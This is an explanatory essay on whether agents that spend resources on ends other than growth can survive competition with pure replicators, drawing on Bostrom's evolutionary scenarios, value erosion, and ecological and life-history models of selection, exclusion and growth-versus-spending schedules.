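# Can agents that pursue ends beyond replication keep pace with pure replicators?

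## What is a pure replicator, and why might it win?

A pure replicator is an agent that puts every resource it controls into growing or copying itself. The idea comes up in evolutionary biology, economics and speculation about the far future. A mixed agent puts some of its resources into other ends, such as play, art, honesty, safety or the welfare of others. The fraction of an agent's resources that goes to those other ends is its diversion, written *c*, which is zero for a pure replicator. Nearly every human is a mixed agent, and so is any firm that gives to charity or keeps a nicer office than it needs. A number of philosophers and political scientists worry that mixed agents may be unable to keep pace with pure replicators when they compete.

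Replication takes different forms in different agents. An organism replicates by producing offspring that survive to reproduce. A firm seldom creates another firm, but it grows by reinvesting its profits, and its methods spread when other firms imitate them. An AI system replicates when someone runs more copies of it, or trains successors that keep its design and dispositions. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Nick Bostrom (2004) uses "reproductive success" to cover the birth of children, the duplication of digital minds and the spread of forms of organisation. These forms of replication differ greatly in speed. A human couple can have about one child a year, and the child needs some fifteen years to mature. A copied program can start work at once, and Bostrom thinks a population of digital minds might double in days or less.

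Gómez-Emilsson (2016), in *Wireheading Done Right*, introduced the term "pure replicator" for an intelligence that does not care how its own experiences feel, or anyone else's, and that invests everything in surviving and reproducing. Gómez-Emilsson (2017), in *The Universal Plot*, recast ethics as a struggle between consciousness and pure replicators. The argument about competition requires only that an agent divert nothing from survival and reproduction. A bacterium, which may feel nothing, or a firm, which has no feelings apart from those of its staff, would qualify if it met that condition. Food, repairs and defence do not count as diversion when they serve later growth, because an agent must survive to reproduce. A company orchestra does count, even if it happens to attract good recruits. Whether the orchestra slows the company's growth is a separate question, and the answer affects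 whether agents with other ends can keep pace with pure replicators.

### The argument in five premises

The case for expecting pure replicators to win runs as follows.

1. Resources are limited.
2. Agents differ in how much they divert to ends other than growth.
3. Agents pass this difference on to their offspring, copies, successors or imitators.
4. The diverted resources would otherwise have raised the agent's growth.
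5. Nothing offsets the loss.

If all five premises hold, agents with low diversion multiply faster than agents with high diversion, and the mixed agents' share of the total shrinks. This is selection, a change in a population's make-up that occurs because some types grow or copy faster than others. It doesn't require agents to attack each other. Later sections test the premises against evidence from organisms, families, markets and AI.

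The first premise, that resources are scarce, matters less than it seems to. A mixed agent that keeps growing more slowly than its rivals will lose share even if resources are endless. Scarcity determines whether it also loses ground in absolute terms, because once the total stops rising, one side can gain only by taking from the other. Bostrom thinks scarcity would return quickly in a world of digital minds. Even a civilisation that spread in all directions at the speed of light would gain new resources only at a rate proportional to the square of the time elapsed, while an unchecked population grows exponentially and would eventually outgrow them. A welfare programme that promised every copied mind a minimum income without limiting copying would soon go bankrupt. Bostrom attributes the present abundance to the fact that humans reproduce slowly and most want fewer children than they could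 support, and both of these may change.

On the second premise, a handful of pure replicators would be enough to start the process. Bostrom thinks it is safe to assume that some people alive today would copy themselves many times and give up their leisure to get ahead if they could become digital minds. It is less certain that descendants would keep the same aims, because children often reject their parents' way of life and a firm can change character under a new chief executive. Software can be copied exactly, but exact copying would preserve a mixed agent's love of music as faithfully as a pure replicator's lack of it, so it does not favour either side by itself. Bostrom is concerned about changes that error-checking would miss. Minds that learn, install new capacities or swap parts with other minds may drift in ways that nobody predicted, and any that drift towards pure replication will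 then multiply.

The last two premises look the weakest. The fourth fails for a firm that has more cash than it can usefully invest, because money spent on a sculpture garden would otherwise have sat in the bank. The fifth fails when the agent recovers what it spent in some other way, as when honesty brings in customers, or when a law or a subsidy makes up the difference. In either case, a mixed agent could keep pace while still diverting resources to its other ends.

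### Where the worry comes from

Bostrom had already listed "evolution into oblivion" in *Existential Risks* (2002) as one of the "whimpers", meaning catastrophes that arrive gradually. The 2004 essay, which he first circulated in draft in 2001, develops the idea. In it he argues against what he calls the Panglossian view, the belief that evolution, which led from simple cells to minds and cultures, will keep leading somewhere good. He describes two scenarios in which life grows steadily more complex and capable while the things people value disappear. He does not predict that either will happen, but he argues that nobody has strong grounds for ruling them out.

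The first scenario, the mindless outsourcers, begins with mind uploading, a hypothetical technology that scans a brain in fine detail and runs a working model of it on a computer. Some people upload and make many copies of themselves. Engineers learn to isolate single mental abilities as modules and to connect modules taken from different minds. Modules that follow a common standard work together better and earn more, so standards spread. An upload can then rent arithmetic from a specialist supplier instead of knowing any, hire a language module to put its thoughts into words, and hand its decisions to an executive module that reads its goals and manages its assets to suit them. Some uploads would rather keep these abilities themselves. Bostrom compares them to hobbyists who grow their own vegetables or knit their own cardigans. They enjoy it, but they are less efficient and lose out over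 time.

The result might be a world with no place for human-like minds. Bostrom concedes that a mathematics module might work well only when fitted to a particular language module, and both to a particular executive module. The most efficient combination could then be roughly a human mind. But he sees no compelling reason to count on this. The human mind may be the best design only under the constraints of human neurons, whereas digital minds could copy parts at will and send signals between brains at high bandwidth.

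Whether such a world would be bad depends on what replaces the minds. Bostrom points out that people already give some complex entities no moral weight of their own. They dissolve companies without remorse, and a surgeon who removes a diseased part of a brain does not wrong that part. A civilisation made up only of such entities could be richer and cleverer than anything that exists now and still contain nobody whose welfare matters. Bostrom calls this "an uninhabited society". The loss would be the absence of conscious beings of any kind, since he thinks a conscious machine would matter as much as a conscious human.

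In the second scenario, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", consciousness survives but enjoyment disappears. People value humour, love, games, art, dancing, friendship, parenting and much else for their own sake because a taste for these things helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. That taste may not stay useful. The fittest future worker might do nothing but intense, repetitive labour aimed at "improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, a passage from *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) returned to the question of whether such workers would suffer. He warned readers against imagining themselves in the job, since a mind shaped by selection for constant work might feel differently about it. The earlier essay's argument does not depend on their suffering, because a world of fairly contented workers of this kind would still have lost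 most of what makes life worth living.

The hobbyist uploads divert resources to an inefficient way of thinking, while the fun-loving workers divert working hours to fun. Both scenarios assume premises four and five, because Bostrom stipulates that the environment rewards outsourcing and drudgery. They show what follows if the premises are true, but they aren't evidence for them.

Scott Alexander's 2014 essay "Meditations on Moloch" brought this line of thought to a much wider audience. One of its examples is an island of rats with plenty of food and time for art. The rats breed until the island can feed no more of them. One sect then gives up art to spend more time foraging, loses slightly fewer members in each generation, and eventually replaces the others. Alexander finds the same pattern in sweatshops, arms races and cancer. Where competition rewards one quantity, somebody will sacrifice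 another value to get more of it, and the rest must do the same or be outcompeted. In many of these cases every participant would like to escape, so an enforceable agreement could free them all. A pure replicator has no such motive to agree, because competing doesn't require it to give up anything it wants.

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for the general outcome in which competition carries the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Assadi's historical example is the rise of agriculture. Farming produced more food from a given area of land than hunting and gathering, so farmers grew more numerous and tended to win fights over territory. Foragers had to move away, die or take up farming. The early farmers were worse nourished and sicker than the foragers, but after some thousands of years nearly everyone farmed. This is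 good evidence that competition can spread a way of life that makes people worse off. It is weaker evidence about the effects of diverting resources from replication, since the foragers lost because their way of getting food supported fewer people, not because they spent too much on art or leisure.

In *AI Governance* (2020), the political scientist Allan Dafoe generalised a long-standing fear among writers on AI that developers in a race would cut corners on safety to get ahead. He observed that intense competition gives decision-makers a reason to sacrifice any human value that trades off against competitive performance, and suggested privacy, relative equality and markets free of monopoly as present-day examples. He called this process value erosion and credited Bostrom's essay as an earlier treatment. The term covers more than the replacement of one type by another. In an interview with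 80,000 Hours, Dafoe, by then at Google DeepMind, said that pressure from a fitter group can make others adopt its practices or can take their resources. Bostrom adds that a group which expects to lose may drop the pursuits that hold it back in advance, so the values could vanish well before any population died out.

The obvious objection is that centuries of economic and military competition have left people richer and freer. Dafoe (2022) replies that these gains are recent and may have a particular cause. Life did not clearly improve after the invention of farming. It did improve after the industrial revolution, but machines then needed workers, and later economies needed educated ones, so states had a competitive reason to treat their citizens well. An AI that replaced human labour more than it complemented it could remove that reason. This does not show that erosion will follow, but it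 makes the last two hundred years much less reassuring, because their gains may have depended on a demand for workers that may not last.

### Two senses of being outcompeted

When Bostrom writes that one kind of agent outcompetes another, he means either of two outcomes. In absolute loss, the winners gradually acquire what the losers own, until the losers run out of resources and die out. Competition between species usually ends this way. In relative loss, the losers survive indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, but their shares of the population and its wealth keep shrinking. For example, if a community's holdings double from 100 units to 200 while the world's total rises from 1,000 to 10,000, the community becomes twice as rich, but its share drops from 10 percent to 2 percent.

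Bostrom calls this outcome a disaster because of its opportunity cost, though many people would find nothing wrong with it. He compares pure replicators to a fire because they consume space, sunlight and matter that "eudaemonic" agents, his word for those that keep consciousness and interests beyond work, would have put to better use. Strict property rights would protect only what the eudaemonic agents already owned. Most of the universe belongs to nobody, and the more efficient colonisers would reach it first. Bostrom also doubts that the property rights would last. An agent with a shrinking share of the world's wealth has to rely on the restraint of neighbours who could overrun it or rewrite the laws in their own favour, so its relative loss can become an absolute one.

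The objection, then, is that mixed agents never get resources they would otherwise have had, and a falling share is only a sign of that loss. Bostrom accepts that if robots without feelings enlarged the total so much that eudaemonic agents ended up with more than they would otherwise have had, the robots would be a benefit, however small the eudaemonic share became. Calling the outcome a disaster also assumes that it matters a great deal how much flourishing life the universe comes to hold. Somebody who cares only that existing communities go on living well has reason to fear expropriation, but much less reason to mind replicators filling an empty galaxy. Bostrom's remedy is a single world order strong enough to change what competition rewards.

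### Labour, values and the things valued

Much of the public argument about AI and competition is about whether humans can keep up with machines. That question combines three things that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates: the labour, the values that direct it, and the things valued. Suppose a parent hires a security guard to protect the children while they sleep. The guard does the labour, the parent's care for the children directs it, and the children are what the parent values. The children contribute nothing to the work of guarding.

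In most of present life the three are closely linked, since people mainly work for themselves and their families, but they can separate. Carlsmith expects that once AI has developed far enough, biological humans will be hopelessly uncompetitive at almost every kind of work. Human values could still compete if capable AI systems worked on people's behalf, earning money, fending off rivals and bringing back resources for people to spend as they liked. Whether values can compete therefore remains an open question even if human labour can't. It is also the question that matters for mixed agents in general, because a firm or an AI system can have ends beyond growth without any human doing the work.

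Bostrom's hobbyist uploads lose because they insist on doing their own arithmetic. An upload that cared only about, say, the survival of music could rent every module on the market and spend the proceeds on concerts. Outsourcing doesn't help an upload that values its own way of thinking, because that thinking is both the labour and the thing it values. Even when the two are separate, and the hired labour is loyal and as good as anyone's, the concerts cost money that a rival with no interest in music could spend on more labour.

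## How fast does spending on other ends shrink an agent's share?

A rival that skips the concerts and reinvests the money grows slightly faster, and the gap compounds like interest. Suppose that growth is proportional to reinvestment. A pure replicator then grows at some rate *r*, while a mixed agent, which reinvests only the fraction 1 − *c*, grows at (1 − *c*)*r*. After a time *t* the pure replicator has multiplied its holdings by e^(rt) and the mixed agent by e^((1−c)rt). Dividing the mixed agent's figure by the pure replicator's leaves e^(−crt). This is easier to read in doublings. If the pure replicator has doubled *n* times, then e^(rt) equals 2^n, and

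mixed agent's holdings ÷ pure replicator's holdings = starting ratio × 2^(−cn)

If a mixed agent diverts a fraction *c* of its growth to other ends, the ratio of its holdings to a pure replicator's halves every 1/*c* doublings of the pure replicator. That is every 100 doublings at a diversion of 1 percent and every 10 at 10 percent. The mixed agent's share of the total is this ratio divided by one plus the ratio. If the two start equal and the pure replicator doubles 100 times, a mixed agent that diverts 1 percent ends with half as much as its rival, or one third of the total. One that diverts 10 percent ends with 1/1,024 as much, a share of about 0.1 percent. Its loss is only relative, since its own holdings have doubled 90 times, to about 10^27 times their starting size.

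Biologists use the same arithmetic to measure selection. Chevin (2010), in *On measuring selection in experimental evolution*, defines the strength of selection between two genotypes as the difference between their growth rates. If that difference stays constant, the ratio of their numbers changes exponentially and the share of each follows an S-shaped curve. Chevin also shows that a microbe that reproduces by splitting in two and grows 1 percent more slowly loses about 0.7 percent of its relative numbers in each generation, not the 1 percent often assumed, because the figure has to be multiplied by the natural logarithm of 2. The formula assumes that both sides grow exponentially and do not interact, as *Spatial competition constrains resistance to targeted cancer therapy* states in deriving it for competing cell lines. Most of what can save or eliminate a mixed agent happens when one of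 these assumptions fails.

### Head starts and doublings

Assuming equal starts favors the pure replicators, since nearly every agent alive today is a mixed agent. If mixed agents instead begin with 99 percent of the total, then after the same 100 doublings they hold about 98 percent if they divert 1 percent to other ends, and about 9 percent if they divert 10 percent.

| Starting share | Diversion | Share after 44 doublings | Share after 100 doublings |
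|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 42% | 33% |
| 50% | 10% | 4.5% | 0.1% |
| 99% | 1% | 98.6% | 98% |
| 99% | 10% | 82% | 9% |

A head start gives mixed agents more time but doesn't slow the fall in their ratio to pure replicators. Mixed agents that start with 99 percent of the total and divert 1 percent to other ends drop to half of the total after about 660 doublings. Those that divert 10 percent do so after about 66.

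How many years that takes depends on the growth rate. An economy that grows by 3 percent a year doubles about every 23 years, so 100 doublings take about 2,300 years. Bacteria that divide every half hour need about two days. Bostrom's digital minds, if they doubled daily, would need a little over three months. A small diversion that seems harmless over human history could therefore matter within months among agents that copy themselves quickly.

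Humanity's energy use can double only about 44 times before it matches the Sun's output. Humanity uses roughly 20 trillion watts, and the Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, which is about 19 trillion times as much. As the table shows, mixed agents who started with 99 percent of the total and diverted a tenth of their resources would still hold about four fifths of it when the whole output of the Sun was in use. Further doublings would require other stars, where the speed of light limits expansion.

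Joe Carlsmith's *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025) describes locust-like value systems that want only to grow and consume, and that would gain their edge in space. On reaching a galaxy, they might burn all of it to reach the next one 1 percent faster. Agents that wanted the galaxy for anything else, even for making paperclips, would refuse that trade. If a 1 percent edge in speed meant a 1 percent edge in exponential growth, it would take 100 doublings to halve the other agents' holdings relative to the locusts'. Carlsmith leaves open whether the physics of space travel would offer such an edge at all.

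### What a unit of reinvestment is worth

The formula assumes that every unit reinvested adds equally to growth. Often the last units add much less than the first. Let *u* be the share of resources that an agent reinvests, and suppose that its growth rate is

r(u) = r_max [1 − (1 − u)²]

The curve climbs steeply at first and is flat by the time *u* reaches 1. An agent that diverts 10 percent of its resources (*u* = 0.9) grows at 99 percent of the maximum rate. Diverting a fraction *c* reduces growth by *c*² instead of *c*. After 100 doublings from an equal start, the agent that diverts 10 percent holds a third of the total, whereas it would hold a thousandth if the loss were *c*. One that diverts 1 percent holds 49.8 percent. Larger diversions still slow growth considerably, and an agent that diverts half its resources grows a quarter more slowly.

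Real organisms have curves of both shapes, sometimes within one pathway. In *Metabolic flux and fitness*, Dykhuizen, Dean and Hartl (1987) studied how the fitness of bacteria depends on the proteins they use to take in and digest lactose. They used the control coefficient, which is the percentage change in the flow through the pathway when the activity of one protein changes by 1 percent. For the permease, which carries lactose into the cell, it was 0.551, so a cut of 10 percent would slow the flow by roughly 5.5 percent, and even minor cuts affected fitness. They predicted weaker selection on the gene for the enzyme that splits the sugar inside the cell. *Evolutionary pressures on microbial metabolic strategies in the chemostat* generalizes the comparison by relating selection on an enzyme to its control coefficient and its fraction of all the enzyme in the cell. How much fitness an agent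 loses by cutting back therefore depends on where it cuts.

There is some reason to expect flat curves in systems that have already improved a great deal. The 2026 review *Epistasis* describes computer simulations of evolving metabolism in *E. coli* in which later mutations raised growth less than earlier ones. The modellers attribute this to a bottleneck, since speeding up one enzyme helps little when the next one in line can't keep up. But a bottleneck at one site protects mixed agents only if nobody can open another site. A firm that spends spare cash on a sculpture garden loses no ground until a rival spends a similar surplus on a second factory. Likewise, an agent that can copy itself whole can always spend its surplus on another copy when spending more on the original would add little growth.

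Upkeep has the opposite effect and makes diversion slow growth more than the simple formula suggests. Suppose that food, repairs and defence take 80 percent of an agent's income. A pure replicator then grows on the remaining 20 percent. A mixed agent that spends 1 percent of its income on music grows on 19 percent, so its growth rate is 5 percent lower. If the two start equal, the mixed agent holds 3 percent of the total after the pure replicator has doubled 100 times, instead of the third that the simple formula gives. If it diverts 20 percent of its income, it stops growing. The same spending therefore reduces growth by a much larger fraction for an agent close to subsistence than for a rich one.

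### Chance against selection

So far the faster grower always gains. In a small population luck can reverse the result, because one agent happens to have more offspring, or one firm happens to lose its factory to a fire. Geneticists know these random changes in shares as drift. Kimura (1962), in *On the probability of fixation of mutant genes in a population*, worked out the chance that a gene eventually takes over a population, given its advantage, its starting share and the number of individuals. For agents that copy themselves without sex, the formula becomes

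chance of takeover = (1 − e^(−2Nsp)) ÷ (1 − e^(−2Ns))

Here *N* is the number of agents, which stays fixed, *p* is the starting share of the favoured type, and *s* is its advantage per generation. Pure replicators have an *s* of about 0.7 percent against mixed agents that divert 1 percent to other ends. If the two types start with equal shares, the mixed agents still take over about one time in three in a population of 100, and about one time in a thousand in a population of 1,000.

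Selection starts to outweigh drift when the pure replicators' advantage is about one divided by the population size. *Longevity and the drift barrier* states the rule for harmful mutations, which can spread through a population when they reduce fitness by less than 1/Ne. Ne is the effective population size, the size of an idealised population that would drift as much as the real one does, and it can be much smaller than the actual number of individuals. If mixed agents divert 1 percent to other ends, the threshold is around 140 agents. Drift might therefore protect them in an industry of a dozen firms, but it offers little protection in a population of millions.

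Chance is more likely to eliminate the first pure replicator than an established group. Kimura's formula reproduces an older result that a single favourable mutant in a large population survives with a probability of about 2*s*. This is about 1.4 percent for the pure replicator with its 0.7 percent edge, so on average about 70 would have to appear before one spread. That would delay pure replicators considerably if they arise only by rare accident, but hardly at all if people can produce them at will.

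When conditions fluctuate, the better type can lose even in a very large population. Kimura let a gene's advantage vary at random from one generation to the next and found that a gene with an edge on average may still disappear if the variance of the edge is more than twice its mean. In his example, where the variance is ten times the mean and the better gene starts at 1 percent of the population, it takes over only about 3 percent of the time. The pure replicator above, with its average edge of 0.7 percent, could disappear this way if the standard deviation of that edge exceeded about 12 percentage points a generation. Swings of that size are large but conceivable for firms or investors.

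A similar effect occurs in bacteria grown in nearly constant conditions. Ascensao, Lok and Hallatschek (2024), in *Asynchronous abundance fluctuations can drive giant genotype frequency fluctuations*, grew two related strains of *E. coli* together, moving one cell in a hundred to fresh food each day. When they split one culture into eight and treated them identically, the strains' shares diverged faster than ordinary drift can explain, starting with the first day's growth. Both strains' numbers fluctuated strongly and almost in step, with a correlation above 90 percent, but the small mismatch was enough to change their shares. With such fluctuations, the advantage needed for selection to prevail can be far larger than 1/Ne. Ascensao and colleagues found signs of the same effect in published data on yeast, but not in a second pair of *E. coli* strains, which drifted as classical theory predicts.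 A large population is therefore weaker evidence that selection will prevail than the 1/Ne threshold suggests, and nobody can tell how much weaker without measuring the agents in question.

### When the environment is full

Exponential growth ends when room or food runs out. After that, what happens to the mixed agents depends on whether agents have to keep replacing what they lose.

If settlers spread over an empty island and never die or give up land, their shares stop changing once they have claimed every field. On an island of two million fields, a mixed and a pure settler who start with one field each have room for about 20 doublings each. If the mixed settler diverts 1 percent to other ends, its side ends up with 47 percent of the land and keeps that share for good. Chevin simulates a case of this kind with two genotypes that grow by 8 and 9 percent a generation while uncrowded but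 share a population ceiling of 100,000. Selection between them fades to nothing as the population nears the ceiling.

Most agents have to replace losses, since organisms die, machines wear out and customers leave. The standard model of this is the chemostat, a tank that receives fresh nutrient solution at a constant rate and drains at the same rate. Microbes in the tank must grow as fast as the outflow removes them or disappear. Each type has a break-even level of food, at which its growth matches its losses. Ecologists call this level R\*. Under a rule associated with David Tilman, the type with the lowest R\* excludes the others, because it eats the food down to a level too low to sustain them.

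Suppose the pure replicator's growth rate per hour is R/(1 + R), where R is the concentration of food, so its maximum growth rate is 1. If the outflow removes half of the tank's contents per hour, the pure replicator breaks even where R/(1 + R) = 0.5, so its R\* is 1. A mixed agent that diverts 1 percent grows at 0.99 × R/(1 + R) and breaks even at 0.5/0.49, or about 1.02.

If the inflow carries food at a concentration of 10 and each unit eaten makes one unit of microbe, the mixed agent living alone settles at a stock of 8.98, against 9.00 for a pure replicator. When the two share the tank, the pure replicator pulls the food concentration down towards 1. At that level the mixed agent grows at 0.495 an hour and loses 0.5, so its numbers shrink by half a percent an hour. Relative to its rival it halves about every 139 hours, or 100 generations, as the share formula predicts. Because the total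 no longer grows, this relative loss is also an absolute one. Starting from half of the population, the mixed agent takes almost four months to fall to one in a million. If it diverted 10 percent of its growth, the fall would take less than two weeks. An agent that diverted half of its growth would wash out even when alone in the tank, because it could not match the outflow at any concentration of food.

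This outcome does not depend on the round numbers. Rapaport and Veruete (2017), in *A new proof of the competitive exclusion principle in the chemostat*, trace the idea to the Russian biologist Gause, who grew yeasts and single-celled paramecia together in the 1930s and reported that the better competitor regularly eliminated the other. The first mathematical proof came in 1977. Rapaport and Veruete's proof covers any number of species that live on one resource and are removed at the same rate, as long as each grows faster when it has more of that resource. The species with the lowest break-even resource level wins whenever it is present at the start, and every other species eventually declines exponentially relative to it.

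A species can dominate for a while and still lose, because growth curves can cross. Suppose a mixed agent diverts 10 percent to other ends but feeds more efficiently when food is scarce, reaching half of its maximum growth at a concentration of 0.7 instead of 1. The pure replicator grows faster at concentrations above 2. But the mixed agent breaks even at 0.875, below the pure replicator's 1, so it eventually takes over the tank. A mixed agent can therefore beat a pure replicator that feeds less efficiently, though it would lose to an otherwise identical agent that diverted nothing.

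An activity that uses an agent's resources may also return enough benefit to make up for them. *How public can public goods be?* models microbes that use resources to produce food, some of which leaks to neighbours that produce none. In the single-resource case, the producers drive out the non-producers when the part of the benefit they keep exceeds what they give up to produce the food.

Exclusion can be so slow that it looks like coexistence. Rapaport, Dochain and Harmand (2009), in *Long run coexistence in the chemostat with multiple species*, prove that species with nearly identical growth curves can remain together for a very long time, and that a species that will eventually be excluded can gain share before it declines. So even if mixed agents kept or increased their share for a few dozen generations, they could still be excluded later.

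Tilman's rule has done well in tests. *Ecology and evolution of competitive trait variation in natural phytoplankton communities* cites one review in which about 75 percent of tests supported the theory, and another in which 23 of 25 phytoplankton studies strongly supported it. Most of this evidence concerns species competing for a known resource. The paper notes that much less is known about natural communities in changing conditions, and *Mechanistic prediction of community composition across resource conditions and species richness* describes direct empirical studies of the wider approach as rare.

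### Separate niches

Exclusion requires both sides to depend on the same thing. The ecologist Peter Chesson gives a condition for two species that share only some of their resources. Chesson, in *Ecological Niches and Diversity Maintenance*, writes ρ for the overlap in what they use, from 0 for none to 1 for complete, and κ for a species' average fitness. In his model κ is the most that the species could harvest, minus what it needs to break even, divided by how sensitive its growth is to changes in supply. Two species coexist stably if

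ρ < κ₁/κ₂ < 1/ρ

With complete overlap, any difference in fitness leads to exclusion, as in the chemostat. With an overlap of two thirds, one species must be more than one and a half times as fit as the other to drive it out. This is because, with partial overlap, each species holds back its own growth more than its competitor's. When mixed agents become scarce, the resources used mainly by them become plentiful, and their numbers recover. Their share may end up smaller than it began, but it stops falling.

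The amount of diversion this allows again depends on upkeep. An agent that spends a tenth of its harvest on other ends must harvest a ninth more to break even. If it needed a tenth of its maximum harvest to break even before the diversion, κ falls by about 1 percent, and the agent survives beside an otherwise identical pure replicator unless their overlap is nearly complete. If it needed 80 percent, κ falls by 44 percent, and the agent survives only if the overlap is below 0.56.

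Two species of phytoplankton are an example of such a rescue. *Stable coexistence of equivalent nutrient competitors through niche differentiation* reports that *Cyanobium* and *Nannochloropsis* had very similar R\* values for phosphorus, so their shares might be expected to wander at random. Instead, they settled at the same mixture whatever their starting numbers, which the paper attributes to their use of different parts of the light spectrum. Hansen and Hubbell had earlier found neutral coexistence, in which shares do wander at random, in two bacteria with similar needs for the nutrient tryptophan.

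Barabás, D'Andrea and Stump (2018), in *Chesson's coexistence theory*, warn against stretching the condition too far. They reject the claim, sometimes attributed to Chesson, that it proves arbitrarily similar species can coexist stably, and they note that the theory usually can't handle communities of many species. A separate niche also protects mixed agents only from pure replicators that live elsewhere. If a pure replicator moves in and uses exactly the same resources, even the smallest spending on other ends is again enough to make the mixed agents lose. A niche therefore gives them lasting protection only if something about it keeps pure replicators out, or if pursuing the other ends helps an agent live there.

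### Conditions and outcomes

The examples below start from equal holdings unless the table gives another share. Those that mention doublings use 100 of them.

| Condition | What happens to the mixed agent | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential growth, proportional to reinvestment | Relative loss; its own holdings keep growing | Diverting 10% leaves a share of 0.1% |
| Mixed agents start with nearly everything | The ratio falls at the same speed, but the share holds up for longer | From 99%, diverting 1% leaves 98% |
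| Last units reinvested add little | Much slower relative loss | Diverting 10% leaves 33% |
| Upkeep takes most of income | Faster relative loss | With upkeep at 80%, diverting 1% leaves 3% |
| Few agents, small diversion | Chance often decides | Among 100 agents, those diverting 1% take over a third of the time |
| Full environment, nothing to replace | Loss of share stops | Diverting 1% leaves 47% of the island |
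| Full environment, constant losses, one shared resource | Absolute loss, ending in extinction | Diverting 1% halves relative numbers every 100 generations |
| Partly separate resources | Coexistence, if the fitness gap is small enough | At an overlap of two thirds, the rival must be more than 1.5 times as fit to exclude it |

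## What do life-history models say about when to grow and when to spend?

A mixed agent could grow at full speed first and spend on other ends only later, rather than diverting the same fraction of its resources at all times. This policy is called postponement. Biologists have studied a similar choice for decades in life-history theory, which examines how an organism divides limited resources among growth, upkeep and reproduction. For example, a plant can use its sugar to make a seed or to grow a leaf that will produce more sugar later.

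In life-history models, an organism invests in bodily growth so that it can reproduce more later. Replication plays the role of growth for a mixed agent, which makes copies of itself so that it can do more for its other ends later. Making a copy is therefore like a plant growing a leaf, and spending on another end, such as a concert, is like producing a seed.

Life-history models can be used to work out how a mixed agent can get the most of what it wants, but they give no reason to expect that such agents will evolve. Selection favours plants that flower at the right time, because a plant that never flowered would leave no descendants. A mixed agent that stops copying itself to put on concerts gains no selective advantage from doing so, and a rival that never stops ends up with more copies.

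### Grow first, then switch

Cohen (1971), in *Maximizing final yield when growth is limited by time*, worked out the best growth strategy for a plant that lives for one season. If the length of the season is fixed, the plant should put everything into leaves, stems and roots until a certain date, then everything into seeds. A plant that can recycle some of its leaves into seed should switch later.

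In 1976 Macevicz and Oster found the same pattern for insect colonies that last one year, such as those of many wasps and bumblebees. A queen founds the nest in spring, and her workers gather food. The colony can use the food to raise more workers or to raise "sexuals", the young queens and males that carry its genes into the next year. It should raise only workers at first and only sexuals later. *Optimal time--energy allocation and the evolution of colony demography among eusocial insects*, a thesis on the same problem, puts the switch about one generation before the end of the season if returns do not change with scale.

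Macevicz and Oster used optimal control theory, but Poitrineau, Mitesser and Poethke (2009), in *Workers, sexuals, or both?*, showed that ordinary calculus is enough to solve the problem. A new worker is worth raising as long as the food it will gather over its life can produce more sexuals than the colony could have produced with the resources used to raise it. Near the end of the season, a new worker has too little time left to gather that much food.

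The same reasoning gives the date for a mixed agent. As before, *r* is its growth rate at full reinvestment and *u* the fraction it reinvests. Its holdings, now written *R*, grow at the rate

R′ = ruR

The rest, (1 − *u*)*R*, goes to other ends, and the payoff is the total of this spending up to a final date *T*:

payoff = ∫₀ᵀ (1 − u)R dt

Holdings here are like a concert hall, which is still there after the concert. Whatever remains at *T* counts for nothing.

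Suppose that at time *t* the agent has one unit of holdings to assign for a brief moment. If the unit serves other ends, it yields payoff at a rate of 1. If it serves growth, it adds new holdings at a rate of *r*, and each new unit can serve other ends for the remaining time, *T* − *t*. Growth is therefore worth at least *r*(*T* − *t*), and it is the better use as long as this exceeds 1. The switch comes at

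t = T − 1/r

Before this date, the agent could also reinvest the new holdings, which makes growth even more valuable. After it, too little time remains for new holdings to return what the agent put into them. Splitting the resources never helps, because each use returns the same amount per unit however much the agent puts into it.

The growth time, 1/*r*, is how long a fully reinvesting agent takes to multiply its holdings by e (about 2.7). It equals 1.44 doubling times, or about 33 years at a growth rate of 3 percent a year.

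### What switching gains and costs

The table compares four policies over ten growth times (*rT* = 10), in which a pure replicator's holdings grow about 22,000-fold. Payoffs are in units of the agent's starting resources divided by *r*. Shares are for an agent that starts with the same resources as a single pure replicator.

| Policy | Payoff, rT = 10 | Final share, rT = 10 | Final share, rT = 20 |
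|---|---|---|---|
| Never spend | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Switch at T − 1/r | 8,100 | 27% | 27% |
| Always divert 10% | 900 | 27% | 12% |
| Always divert 50% | 150 | 0.7% | 0.005% |

Switching yields nine times as much as a constant diversion of 10 percent. The best constant rate, about 11 percent, does barely better than 10 percent, yielding slightly over 900.

Over ten growth times, the constant diverter and the switcher end with the same share. The final share depends only on the fraction of resources diverted, added up over time, and diverting a tenth for ten growth times reduces growth as much as diverting everything for one. The switcher gets more from its spending, however, because it spends when its holdings are largest. If the horizon doubles, the constant diverter loses twice as much growth, while the switcher still gives up one growth time and ends behind the pure replicator by a factor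 of e, however long the horizon.

The 27 percent is the share at the final date. If the pure replicator keeps growing after *T* while the switcher keeps spending everything, the switcher's size relative to the pure replicator halves each time the pure replicator doubles. Until the switch, the two grow equally fast, so selection favours neither.

An agent can also mistime the switch somewhat and still get most of the best payoff, although it gets nothing if it never switches. Switching two growth times before the end yields 74 percent of the best payoff, and switching half a growth time before the end yields 82 percent.

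### Do real organisms switch?

Some plants fit the rule fairly well. Perennials must save for next year as well as flower, but a 1989 model by Iwasa and Cohen puts their best flowering date at *T* − 1/*f*, where *f* is the growth rate of a small plant. *Testing a General Theory for Optimal Flowering Time in Deciduous Perennial Plants* (Park, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) compared this prediction with the flowering dates of purple loosestrife from 15 Swedish populations and goldenrod from eight. The plants of each species had grown together in one garden, so differences between populations were likely to be inherited.

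A single growth rate for all populations predicted flowering dates poorly. The predictions improved greatly when the researchers allowed slower growth in populations from places with longer seasons. But they estimated the growth rates from the flowering dates instead of measuring them, so the result supports the shape of the curve more than the formula. For loosestrife, the fitted growth time is about two thirds of the season, so plants like these have a horizon of roughly one and a half growth times, far shorter than the ten or twenty in the table.

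Wenk and Falster (2015), in *Quantifying and understanding reproductive allocation schedules in plants*, reviewed 34 studies and found that some perennial species shift abruptly from growth to reproduction but most shift gradually. Only about a hundred kinds of tree, along with some palms, yuccas and giant alpine plants, grow for years, reproduce once and die. Yet in an early model by Cole, a single burst of reproduction always came out best. Biologists call this mismatch Cole's paradox. They have largely resolved it by finding which of the model's assumptions real organisms violate, and mixed agents may violate them too.

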